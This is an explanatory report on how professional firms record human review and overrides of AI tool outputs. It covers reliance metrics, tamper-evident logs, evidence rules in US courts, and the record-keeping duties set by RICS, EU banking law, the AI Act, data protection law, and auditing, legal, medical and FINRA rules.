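A catch rate doesn't show whether the tool misled the lawyer or the lawyer would have made the same mistake alone. Measures of appropriate reliance separate these cases by comparing the lawyer's first view with the final decision. In the 120 matters where the lawyers' first view differed from the tool's, they kept their own view in 60 and switched in 60. Suppose the panel reviews the 60 switches as well and finds that the tool was right in 45 of them.

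| | Kept first view | Switched to the tool's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view right, tool wrong | 42 | 15 | 57 |
| First view wrong, tool right | 18 | 45 | 63 |

Researchers calculate two rates from such a table. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept a correct first view when the advice was wrong, here in 42 of 57 matters, or 74%. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched from a wrong first view when the advice was correct, here in 45 of 63 matters, or 71%.

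The firm needs both rates because either is easy to maximise alone. A lawyer who never changes their mind has perfect self-reliance and zero AI reliance, and a lawyer who always follows the tool has the reverse. Adding the two rates and subtracting 100% gives zero for both lawyers, and averages zero for one who tosses a coin. The firm's lawyers score about 45 percentage points, so they have some ability to tell good advice from bad. However, the first row has only 57 matters, so the Wilson interval for self-reliance runs from 61% to 83%, and figures for individual lawyers would be far less certain.

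The table also shows that in 15 of the 44 missed errors, the lawyer had the right answer and abandoned it after seeing the tool's output, which is consistent with automation bias. In the other 29 or so, the lawyer had already made the same mistake as the tool. Telling lawyers to trust the tool less would not have prevented those errors, since the lawyers would have given the wrong advice without it.

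The lawyers' first views were right in about 408 matters and the tool's recommendations in about 414. The final advice was right in about 438, because switching corrected 45 wrong first views and made 15 correct ones wrong. In this example, the lawyers and the tool together did better than either alone, even though the lawyers caught only about half of the tool's mistakes.

If the log contains probabilities, the firm can instead use the weight of advice, which measures how far a lawyer moves towards the tool's estimate. It should average the weight separately for matters where the tool's estimate was closer to the outcome than the lawyer's first view and matters where it was further away. A lawyer who averages 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second is using the tool selectively, while one who averages 0.4 in both follows it equally whether it helps or not. The retailer's matter, with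 a weight of 0.2, belongs in the second group, but a single result can't show whether the lawyer judged the tool's estimate well or was lucky.

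## When a log can prove what happened

Override rates and catch rates can't settle a dispute over a single piece of advice. Suppose the retailer had lost its unfair dismissal case and now claims that nobody at the law firm read the minutes of the disciplinary hearing. The firm produces its log, where the entry for 4 March reads, "Second partner read the minutes and agreed." The retailer's new lawyers can question that entry on four grounds:

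- Authenticity: is this the firm's log, and has anybody altered it?
- Completeness: did the firm leave anything out, such as a second run of the tool that gave a different estimate?
- Timing: did the partner write the entry on 4 March, or after the retailer complained?
- Content: does the entry contain the fact in dispute?

Doing well on one ground does not help a record on the others. A log that nobody could have altered may have no field for who read what. A partner's dated handwriting in the margin of the minutes could settle the dispute even though it has no technical protection.

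### What a record must contain to answer a question

In the July 2026 report on runtime records, Janssen proposes a test for the fourth ground, content. The test covers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. A record can be used to answer such a question only if it classifies events by the categories that matter in law and includes the relation the answer depends on, such as where a piece of information came from, who had authority, or which event happened first.

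The question "Was a human able to intervene?" illustrates the test. Suppose the law firm lets its AI tool email settlement offers to the other side, and at 14:00 the tool sends an offer that the client never approved. A bare log might contain only "offer sent, 14:00, permitted". For anyone to answer the question from the log, it would also need to record who had the authority to stop the email at 14:00, when that person received the draft, and how they could have cancelled it. If a partner received the draft at 13:58 and could cancel it with one click, the log would show that the partner had two minutes to intervene.

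Even with a good record, somebody still has to decide whether two minutes were enough. That depends on how long the offer was and what else the partner was doing at the time, and the record narrows the argument to those points. Janssen limits the test to findings of fact and excludes evaluative questions such as fairness, but deciding whether the time was enough is partly an evaluation.

The two features are necessary but not sufficient. A record with both can still be incomplete, wrongly classified or written in bad faith. Janssen claims that such a record is legible but does not claim that it is true.

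Janssen's case for necessity is close to a matter of definition, because a log can't be used to answer questions that depend on information it lacks. Janssen starts from a bare log that contains an action, its time and whether the system permitted it, and then shows that four legal questions depend on other information. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if the records organisations already keep have both features.

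Janssen plans an experiment that could show whether the criterion matters in practice. Three panels of practitioners would receive the same cases. One panel would see a bare action log, another that log plus a record of where information came from, and the third a record with both features. If the panel with the bare log answers the relational questions as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion is false or trivial. The July 2026 version reports no results because Janssen had not yet recruited the panels.

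### "Did the adviser check this figure before signing?"

Professional advisers are more likely to be asked whether they checked something than whether they stopped an automated action. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client in a letter of 5 June that a fund charges 0.75% a year. The client later finds that the charge was 1.25% and asks whether the adviser checked the figure.

The firm first has to define what counts as a check, such as comparing the figure with its source document. The record then has to show that this adviser checked this figure, in the draft they signed, before signing it. The table shows four entries that a firm might have.

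| Entry | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "Letter signed, 5 June, 16:20" | The adviser signed the letter |
| "Fund factsheet opened, 5 June, 15:50" | The adviser had the source on screen, but may have looked at another part of it |
| "Figures checked: yes" | The adviser claims to have checked something, but not which figures, which draft or when |
| "5 June, 15:52: compared the 0.75% charge in draft 3 with the factsheet of 1 May; same. Signed draft 3 at 16:20" | The adviser checked this figure before signing, if the entry is true |

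Only the last entry passes Janssen's test, and it also helps explain the mistake. If the fund raised its charge on 1 June, the adviser did check the figure, but against an outdated factsheet.

A court may accept less than Janssen's test requires. Under that test, the record must be able to settle the question by itself, whereas a judge in a civil case usually decides what is more likely than not from all the evidence. The entry about opening the factsheet, the adviser's testimony and a printed copy with the charge circled might together persuade a judge, although none would be enough alone.

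A bare log can also prove that no check took place. If the adviser signed on 5 June and the firm first received the factsheet on 6 June, the adviser can't have checked anything against it before signing. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim is damaging for the same reason. A bare log is therefore more useful to the firm's opponents than to the firm, since it can sometimes prove that the adviser failed to check but can hardly ever prove that a check happened.

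The designers of a log decide what it can prove, often years before a dispute. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of exercises on AI evidence for lawyers, gives the example of an organisation that logs who approved an output but not how long the output was open, so it cannot prove how long the approver looked at it. Keeping a prompt for 30 days rather than 400, or logging only one request in a hundred, also limits what can be proved later.

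The same exercise describes a log as the first draft of its operator's defence, then tests that claim in a simulated cross-examination. The test does not support the accusation of bad motive, because an engineer who logs one request in a hundred may only want to save storage. The firm still has no record of the other 99. The exercise supports a narrower, more useful conclusion that firms design their logs, so opposing lawyers should ask how the firm designed its log as well as what the log contains.

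### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same code, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

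The three probabilities in the retailer's matter (60%, 35% and 55%) can show the effect. Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits. Then suppose someone later changes the tool's estimate from 35% to 65% to hide the disagreement between the lawyer and the tool.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's first view, 60% | 060 | 060 |
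| Tool's estimate, 35% (changed to 65%) | 455 | 485 |
| Lawyer's final advice, 55% | 240 | 450 |

The final advice is the same in both versions, but its hash differs because the hash depends on the altered entry. In a log of 500 matters, the change would alter every later hash. It is easy to find a different entry that produces the same hash with a toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with a real one such as SHA-256.

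The chain alone gives little protection against the person who controls it. That person could change 35% to 65%, recalculate everything that follows, and produce a log that is consistent from beginning to end. A trusted timestamp prevents this in four steps:

1. The firm's software calculates the latest hash, here 240.
2. It sends that hash, but no client data, to an outside timestamping service.
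3. The service adds the time and signs both with its own key.
4. Anyone who later checks the log recalculates the chain and compares the result with the signed hash. The altered log gives 450, which does not match.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of a log-signing tool, describes a related design that signs each of an AI agent's actions with a key the agent does not hold and stores the receipts where the agent cannot reach them. This protects the log from the agent, but a firm accused of negligence needs to counter the suspicion that its own staff changed the log, so someone outside the firm should hold the signed hashes.

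The interval between timestamps also matters. If the law firm obtains one every midnight, staff can rewrite that day's entries until then without leaving a trace. The timestamp for 3 March would prove that the retailer's entries existed by the end of the day, but not that the lawyer recorded 60% at 10:05, before seeing the tool's estimate at 10:12. To prove that order, the firm would need to timestamp the lawyer's estimate before the software displayed the tool's. A nightly timestamp is enough for most disputes, because if a complaint arrives a year later, nobody can then rewrite the 3 March entries without being detected.

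### What tamper evidence cannot show

If the second partner never opened the minutes but wrote "read the minutes and agreed", the hash chain will preserve the false entry. *Agentic process evidence*, which proposes signed records for software written by AI agents, acknowledges that a valid signature shows which signer produced a record, but not whether the record's claims are true or whether it includes every relevant fact.

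Signing doesn't prevent deletion either. If someone removes an entry from the middle of a chain, the next hash no longer matches. If someone removes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid, and a reader can detect the loss only with a later timestamp or another copy. An output that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain.

A firm can check that its log is complete only by comparing it with a separate source. If the vendor's usage report shows 500 outputs and the log contains 460, the firm has 40 to explain. The comparison should use a count that the staff who keep the log can't edit.

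A log can be used as evidence even if someone could have altered it without detection. Courts regularly accept emails, spreadsheets and phone records that have no hash chain. Protection against alteration makes a log harder to challenge, but Help Net Security goes too far in claiming that a log without it has no evidentiary value.

### Authentication and hearsay in US courts

In US federal courts, a party that offers a document must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the document is what the party claims. The standard is low, and a witness who knows the record can usually meet it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can instead describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result.

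Parties seldom rely on that second method, though it sounds ideal for logs. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two cases. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 cases.

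A court in Mississippi rejected data about a UPS truck's movements that was supported only by written certificates, because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A court in New York refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance, because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A certificate stating only that a log came from a law firm's server could meet the same objection. The firm would do better to offer a witness who can explain how the system identifies users, assigns times and stores entries.

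The log must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes people's out-of-court statements when a party offers them to prove that what they state is true. An entry in an override log is part machine output and part human statement. The computer supplied the time of 11:30, which is not hearsay because the rule covers only statements by people. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule fits AI output badly because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But a person made the statement "Second partner read the minutes and agreed", so if the firm offers it to prove that the partner read the minutes, it is hearsay and needs an exception.

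The obvious exception is Rule 803(6), which covers business records. A person with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The firm must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness or a certificate has to establish these facts. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that the record's source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

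These conditions favour a firm that logs every matter over one that writes an entry only when a partner foresees trouble. The firm added the retailer's outcome 11 months after the advice, but the entry would probably qualify because the firm recorded it near the time of the judgment. A reason the lawyer wrote after a complaint would probably not qualify. The exception matters mainly when the firm relies on its own log, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The retailer could therefore use the same entries against the firm.

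In England, civil courts generally admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it, so a log entry's late date would affect how much the judge believed it but would not keep it out of evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707 and the draft rule on fabrications

A party in a US court can currently offer an AI tool's output through a witness who ran the tool but doesn't know how it works. In August 2025, the federal advisory committee on evidence published a proposed Rule 707 on "machine-generated evidence" to address this problem. The rule would apply the reliability standards for experts to such evidence when a party offers it without an expert and the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony.

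The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new text covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances.

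The revised version would need another round of public comment, so it could not take effect before December 2029 and may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

Whether Rule 707 would apply to a log depends on what the log is offered to prove. If the law firm offers the tool's 35% estimate to prove that the retailer had a weak case, the output serves as expert opinion and the rule would apply. If the firm offers it to prove what the lawyer saw at 10:12, the firm is not asking the court to believe the estimate. Disputes about whether a professional exercised judgement will mostly involve this second use, so the rule would probably affect override logs less than its subject suggests.

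It could matter more for calibration logs. Some commentators have argued that unbiased validation tests can show that an AI system is reliable even without an expert. The firm's record of 200 decided matters is a kind of validation test, but the firm is not an unbiased tester. The record also shows that the tool was overconfident when it stated 90% confidence.

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c), on evidence fabricated with generative AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the September 2026 version, which the committee had not approved. A party alleging fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of it. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough.

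The draft covers documents as well as recordings, so a client could use it to argue that a firm had an AI tool write its override reasons after the complaint arrived. The committee's reporter has suggested several facts that could support such an allegation, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and known use of generative AI by the party offering the item. The last would apply to any firm that drafts with AI. An outside timestamp from the week of the advice would be a strong reply, but it would prove only that the text existed by then, not that a lawyer wrote it.

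Such allegations have been rare so far. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey did not cover logs, and it could not include fabrications that nobody noticed.

### Rulings on AI logs and the state of ISO/IEC 24970

ComplexDiscovery reported on 30 August 2026 that no court order had yet squarely tested the authentication of an AI agent's log. Courts have dealt with related questions, including whether a party must disclose its prompts. In June 2026, the court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.* treated document review with generative AI as a form of technology-assisted review, an established way of finding relevant documents with software. It refused to order further validation because the other side had not shown a specific deficiency in the documents produced. Courts may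 treat professional advice similarly and ask for detailed records only after someone has identified a mistake, but one ruling about document production is weak evidence for that.

ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on AI system logging, could eventually give courts and firms a common benchmark. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and the ballot on the final draft opened on 28 August 2026. Such ballots normally last eight weeks, so voting should have closed in late October. A firm should confirm that ISO has published the standard before citing it in a contract.

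Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage and was still out for public comment in August. VDE, a German technical association, says the European draft refers to the ISO one and covers, among other things, the events a deployer needs to monitor. Both documents are about logging by AI systems, so they are more likely to improve a vendor's system logs than a firm's decision records.

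### Who checked the references in Deloitte's report?

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. According to press reports, an academic at the University of Sydney had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. In a corrected version, Deloitte removed these references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

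These reports established that the references were wrong, but not who had checked them, if anyone had. Several records that a consulting firm might keep would help only in part:

- The AI tool's log could show whether the tool produced a reference and who entered the prompt.
- The document's version history could show who put the reference into the report and when.
- The partner's sign-off could show who approved the report.
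- A completed checklist could show who claimed to have checked the references.

None of these would prove that a named person had looked for a particular work before the report went out. To prove that, the firm would need one row for each reference, recording the checker's name, the date, the draft, and whether the source existed and supported the sentence that cited it. The adviser's entry about the 0.75% charge has the same structure.

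A hash chain would add little to such a sheet. It could show that nobody filled in the rows after the academic complained, but not whether the checker had entered "yes" carelessly. The firm could do more by requiring the checker to attach the cited page to each row. If the cited book did not exist, the checker could no longer just tick a box. They would have to attach a page from the wrong book or forge one, and a second reader would have a good chance of noticing either.

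## What laws, regulators and professional bodies require

Since March 2026, surveyors have had to state in writing whether they can rely on an AI output. Most other advisers have only recommendations about AI records, plus older duties of care, supervision and record-keeping. Those duties don't mention AI, but they are hard to meet without some record of how a person reached the advice.

A surveyor who breaks a mandatory rule can face discipline for that alone, whereas a US brokerage firm that keeps no log of its AI prompts has only ignored a suggestion. That isn't a breach in itself, but the firm's regulator may still ask how it supervised its staff. Lawyers' briefings for clients often list further records to keep, many of which the lawyers have inferred from general duties.

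### What surveyors must record

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) sets standards for surveyors worldwide. Its standard on AI (Pullinger and Rowlands) uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for best practice, which a surveyor can replace with an alternative that works at least as well. The recording duties described here are all mandatory. RICS considers its standards in disciplinary proceedings and expects judges to take them into account too. Where the standard conflicts with local law, the law prevails, but the surveyor has to record the conflict and report it to RICS.

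The standard covers AI outputs that have a material impact on the surveying service. Whether an impact is material depends on whether the output can influence how the surveyor delivers the service, and on the kind of influence. Pullinger and Rowlands give three examples: a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, text that makes up a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

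The standard requires a firm to record its decision and reasons if it decides that its use of AI will have a material impact, but not if it decides the impact will not be material. This omission is odd because the second decision exempts the firm from most of the other requirements and a dissatisfied client is more likely to question it, so a careful firm would record its decision and reasons in either case.

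The surveyor must decide whether each material output is reliable and put the decision in writing. The table shows what the decision must contain, with a hypothetical entry for an AI summary of a shop lease.

| Required content | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The landlord sent the complete lease, including later amendments |
| Key concerns about reliability, including the underlying data | The summary may omit unusual clauses. The supplier has not described its training data |
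| Reason for each concern | The summary leaves out the tenant's right to end the lease in year three. The supplier did not answer two written requests |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | Read the break, rent review and service charge clauses in the lease itself. Nothing further on the training data |
| Effect on overall reliability, with a conclusion | Reliable on rent and length of term. Reasonable to use in the report once the surveyor has added the break clause |

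A named surveyor with appropriate qualifications must prepare this document or supervise its preparation, and must accept responsibility for using the output. An "approve" button alone would not meet these requirements.

If the surveyor concludes that the output can't reasonably be used for its purpose, they must tell the client in writing and give their reasoning or a summary of it, which in effect discloses one kind of override. Clients can also ask for written information about reliability decisions, including decisions to accept an output. They can ask about the type of system, its limitations, the checks the firm made before using it, and how the firm manages the risks. A surveyor should therefore write each reliability decision knowing that the client may read it.

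RICS accepts that writing a decision for every output is generally neither necessary nor proportionate when a firm automates outputs or produces them in high volume. The firm must instead check randomly selected outputs for quality at regular intervals (dip sampling). It remains accountable for every output, including those it didn't sample. The standard doesn't define "high volume" or set a sample size or interval, so two firms could comply with very different amounts of checking.

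Firms must keep several other records about their systems:

- a written assessment, made before first use, of whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task (a standing policy is acceptable if the firm reviews it periodically);
- a register of each AI system with a material impact, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review;
- a risk register, which the staff who make decisions about AI must review at least quarterly;
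- a file of written questions to the supplier, its answers, and any practical tests of the system.

The risk register has to cover bias, wrong outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system, and what happens to data the firm enters. Each risk needs a likelihood, an impact, a plan, a statement of how much risk the firm will accept, and a red, amber or green rating or similar. If a supplier refuses to answer questions about its training data or its liability, the firm doesn't have to reject the system, but it must record the missing information as a risk.

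Before using the AI, the firm must tell clients in writing when and why it will use it. The terms of engagement must also explain how clients can contest the use of AI, seek redress, and opt out if that is possible.

Sawhney and colleagues, who work for RICS, argue that the reliability decision is not new work because it applies an existing professional duty to a new kind of input. That is true of the judgement, since surveyors have always had to decide whether to trust a trainee's summary of a lease. But documenting the decision is new work, because surveyors did not usually have to write down their concerns about a trainee.

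A surveyor could meet all these requirements and still have an incomplete override log. The standard doesn't require surveyors to record the prompt, the model version or their own first view, and it sets no retention period for reliability decisions. It also doesn't require a calibration log, since surveyors don't have to record stated probabilities or later outcomes.

### Rating overrides at banks

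EU banks have had a stricter duty for more than a decade. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation applies to banks that are permitted to use borrower ratings from their own models when calculating how much capital they need. These banks must document when a person may override a model's inputs or outputs, and who may approve this. They must also document each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the affected loans performed, including the results for each responsible person.

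Suppose a credit officer upgrades 200 borrowers from a grade with an expected default rate of 4% to one with an expected rate of 2%. About 4 of them should default within the year if the officer is right, and about 8 if the model is right. If 9 default, the bank has a reason to question the officer's upgrades, because there would be only about a 1 in 50 chance of 9 or more defaults if the true rate were 2%.

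The bank can make this comparison because Article 176 of the same regulation requires it to keep rating histories, the names of those responsible for ratings, and the default rates that followed. Its records therefore include the ratings that nobody overrode.

In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve took a similar approach without making it law. It told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need revision.

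These rules don't transfer easily to other professions. A borrower either repays or defaults, usually within a period the bank set beforehand, whereas most of the law firm's matters settle. But the firm can still copy the parts that don't depend on outcomes, such as naming who may approve an override.

### Which advisory tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, and they don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many of these systems, but the EU postponed them in an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which National Law Review reports came into force on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the four articles most relevant here (12, 14, 19 and 26).

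The new start dates depend on which annex covers the system. Duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the dates because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

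Most AI tools that professionals use to prepare advice are probably not high-risk. The table sorts some typical uses.

| Use of the AI tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screening job applicants, or deciding whom to promote or dismiss | Yes, Annex III |
| Assessing whether a person is creditworthy | Yes, Annex III, except for detecting fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes, Annex III |
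| Helping a judge research the law and apply it to the facts | Yes, Annex III |
| Diagnosing disease, if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes, Annex I |
| Estimating a client's chance of winning, for the client's own lawyer | Not listed |
| Valuing a building or summarising a lease | Not listed |
| Recommending investments to a client | Not listed |
| Choosing which transactions an auditor should test | Not listed |

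The law firm's tool is in the "not listed" group, even though it is used on employment matters, because it estimates whether a tribunal will uphold a dismissal claim and does not decide whom to dismiss. If the retailer had used an AI tool to choose which employee to dismiss, the tool would have been high-risk. The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider intended, so a firm that uses a general tool for a listed purpose should take legal advice before relying on the provider's label.

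Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already completed. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The amendment, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, simplified the registration of exempt systems but kept the provider's duty to document its assessment before selling the system. National authorities should be able to request that document, so a firm buying an exempt tool should ask for it too.

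### Logs, oversight and retention under the AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

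Only Article 12(3) contains a detailed list of fields, and it applies only to certain systems for identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These systems must record:

- when each use began and ended;
- the reference database the system searched;
- the input that produced a match;
- the people who verified the result.

The fourth field is the only one that identifies a human reviewer. It corresponds to Article 14's rule that at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A vendor would be wrong to advertise these four fields as the AI Act's general minimum.

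The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, mainly requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. The article gives them the power to override but doesn't require them to record when or why they do so.

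Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. An override log could supply that reason. If a company's recruiters override a screening tool 30 times because it misreads foreign qualifications, the company can't easily argue later that it had no warning.

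activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same rule for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so a longer period may apply.

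Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs only if the logs are under their control. If a vendor runs the tool on its own servers, the deployer may hold none, and would then depend on its contract to get them from the vendor.

Six months is also too short for most disputes about advice. In England, a client usually has six years to sue a professional for negligence. If the law firm had deleted its logs after six months, it would have lost the tool's March estimate for the retailer in September, five months before the tribunal decided the case. Although the law firm's tool is not high-risk, a firm that adopted the Act's minimum as a general policy would delete most of its evidence before it knew which matters were in dispute.

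### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Data protection law is already in force and applies to some decisions that the AI Act does not cover. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of the rule, and a decision now counts as solely automated there if it had no meaningful human involvement.

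These rules protect the person the decision is about, who may not be the adviser's client. An insurer makes such a decision when it refuses a claim, as does a lender when it rejects an applicant. A lawyer's recommendation to contest a claim is unlikely to count, because the client decides what to do.

European data protection authorities said in guidelines first issued in 2017 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The batch signing that ProPublica reported at Cigna would almost certainly not meet this standard. The authorities also asked organisations to record in their impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage.

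Having a person make the final decision may not be enough either. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to sign a contract. Records of how lenders use the scores would help show whether they do. If a lender's staff almost never depart from the score, the lender will find it harder to argue that they weigh it against other evidence, even if the score is accurate.

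The UK regulator advises organisations to log each override and the reason for it. This is guidance, so an organisation could use another method, but it has a binding duty of accountability and must be able to show that it complies with the law. An organisation that claims its reviewers were meaningfully involved should therefore expect to have to prove it, and a log of both acceptances and overrides is probably the simplest way to do so.

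### Audit files

Auditors already have to document significant judgements, whether or not they use AI. The requirements are in ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, which the UK has adopted with additions. The file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work done, the evidence obtained, and the significant judgements and conclusions. It must also show who did the work and when, and who reviewed it, when and to what extent.

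Suppose an AI tool flags 40 unusual payments and the auditor dismisses 25 as harmless. If dismissing them required significant judgement, a note that the auditor "reviewed the flagged items" would probably not meet documentation requirements, because another auditor would need to know why, for example, a payment to a director's relative was harmless. The file should also explain how the tool selected the 40 payments, because the auditor relied on the tool to exclude thousands of others.

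The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in June 2025, including an illustrative example and advice on documenting AI tools. It issued further AI guidance in 2026. The guidance helps auditors apply the standards but doesn't replace them, so the audit file must still comply with ISA 230.

Alongside the 2025 guidance, the FRC published a review of the six largest audit firms. The review found that the firms generally did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. A firm could therefore document every audit well and still be unable to show that the tools helped.

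International standards ordinarily require firms to keep audit files for at least five years from the date of the audit report. In the US, the period is seven years. If AI output forms part of the audit evidence and the auditor lets the vendor delete it after six months, the file could be incomplete for most of the retention period.

### Lawyers' duty to verify

No general rule requires US lawyers to log their use of AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the association's existing model rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

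According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise many contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts, and found them accurate. This resembles the dip samples that RICS requires, except that the lawyer does the testing beforehand. The opinion includes no instruction to keep the test results, but a lawyer who relies on such a test should keep them and record the model version.

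Under the opinion's advice on fees, a lawyer who charges by the hour can bill for time spent entering information into the tool and checking the draft. The bill could be another useful record because it may show how long the review took, though a lawyer on a fixed fee may have no such record.

Managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow the professional rules. The English High Court has since gone further in *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), which concerned false citations. It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. It also called for practical and effective measures from the leaders of the profession, including heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners, and said that in future cases of this kind it would ask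 whether they had met those responsibilities. Records showing that lawyers followed a written policy would be better evidence of this than the policy alone.

Courts may also come to expect professionals to check AI outputs as part of ordinary care. Sawhney and colleagues cite an article from ConsensusDocs, a coalition that develops construction contracts, that describes such checking as an emerging standard of care across professions. This is a prediction about how courts will develop negligence law. If it is right, professionals will need to show that they checked, but the law won't necessarily prescribe the form of the record.

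### Doctors' notes and feedback from clinical software

The UK's General Medical Council requires doctors to keep clear, accurate and contemporaneous records, regardless of the software they use. These should usually include the relevant findings, the decisions made and who is making the record. The Council doesn't mention AI recommendations in this requirement, but if a doctor rejects a tool's warning about a drug because the patient has taken it safely for years, that reason is relevant to the decision and belongs in the notes.

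A more specific US federal rule, known as HTI-1 and finalised in December 2023, required certified health record systems to let users give feedback on certain decision-support recommendations. The systems also had to be able to export that feedback with the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Unlike a CDS Hooks message, the export identifies the person who acted. The US government has since proposed cutting back its certification rules, so a clinic should check the current text before relying on HTI-1.

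The rule required developers to provide the function, but doctors did not have to use it. It covered recommendations based on established evidence, but not those from predictive AI models. A hospital could therefore own certified software and still have an empty override log.

### What FINRA suggests

FINRA oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *GenAI*, part of FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, lists practices that firms "may want to consider" but are not required to adopt. They include storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version staff used and when, and having people review outputs for errors and bias.

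FINRA suggests that firms keep prompt logs but does not require them to. The binding requirement is in its Rule 3110, under which a firm must have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and suited to its business. A small broker that uses AI only to summarise research might satisfy the rule with spot checks. A large broker whose staff use AI to draft thousands of client messages would find it harder to explain, without a log, how it supervised that work.

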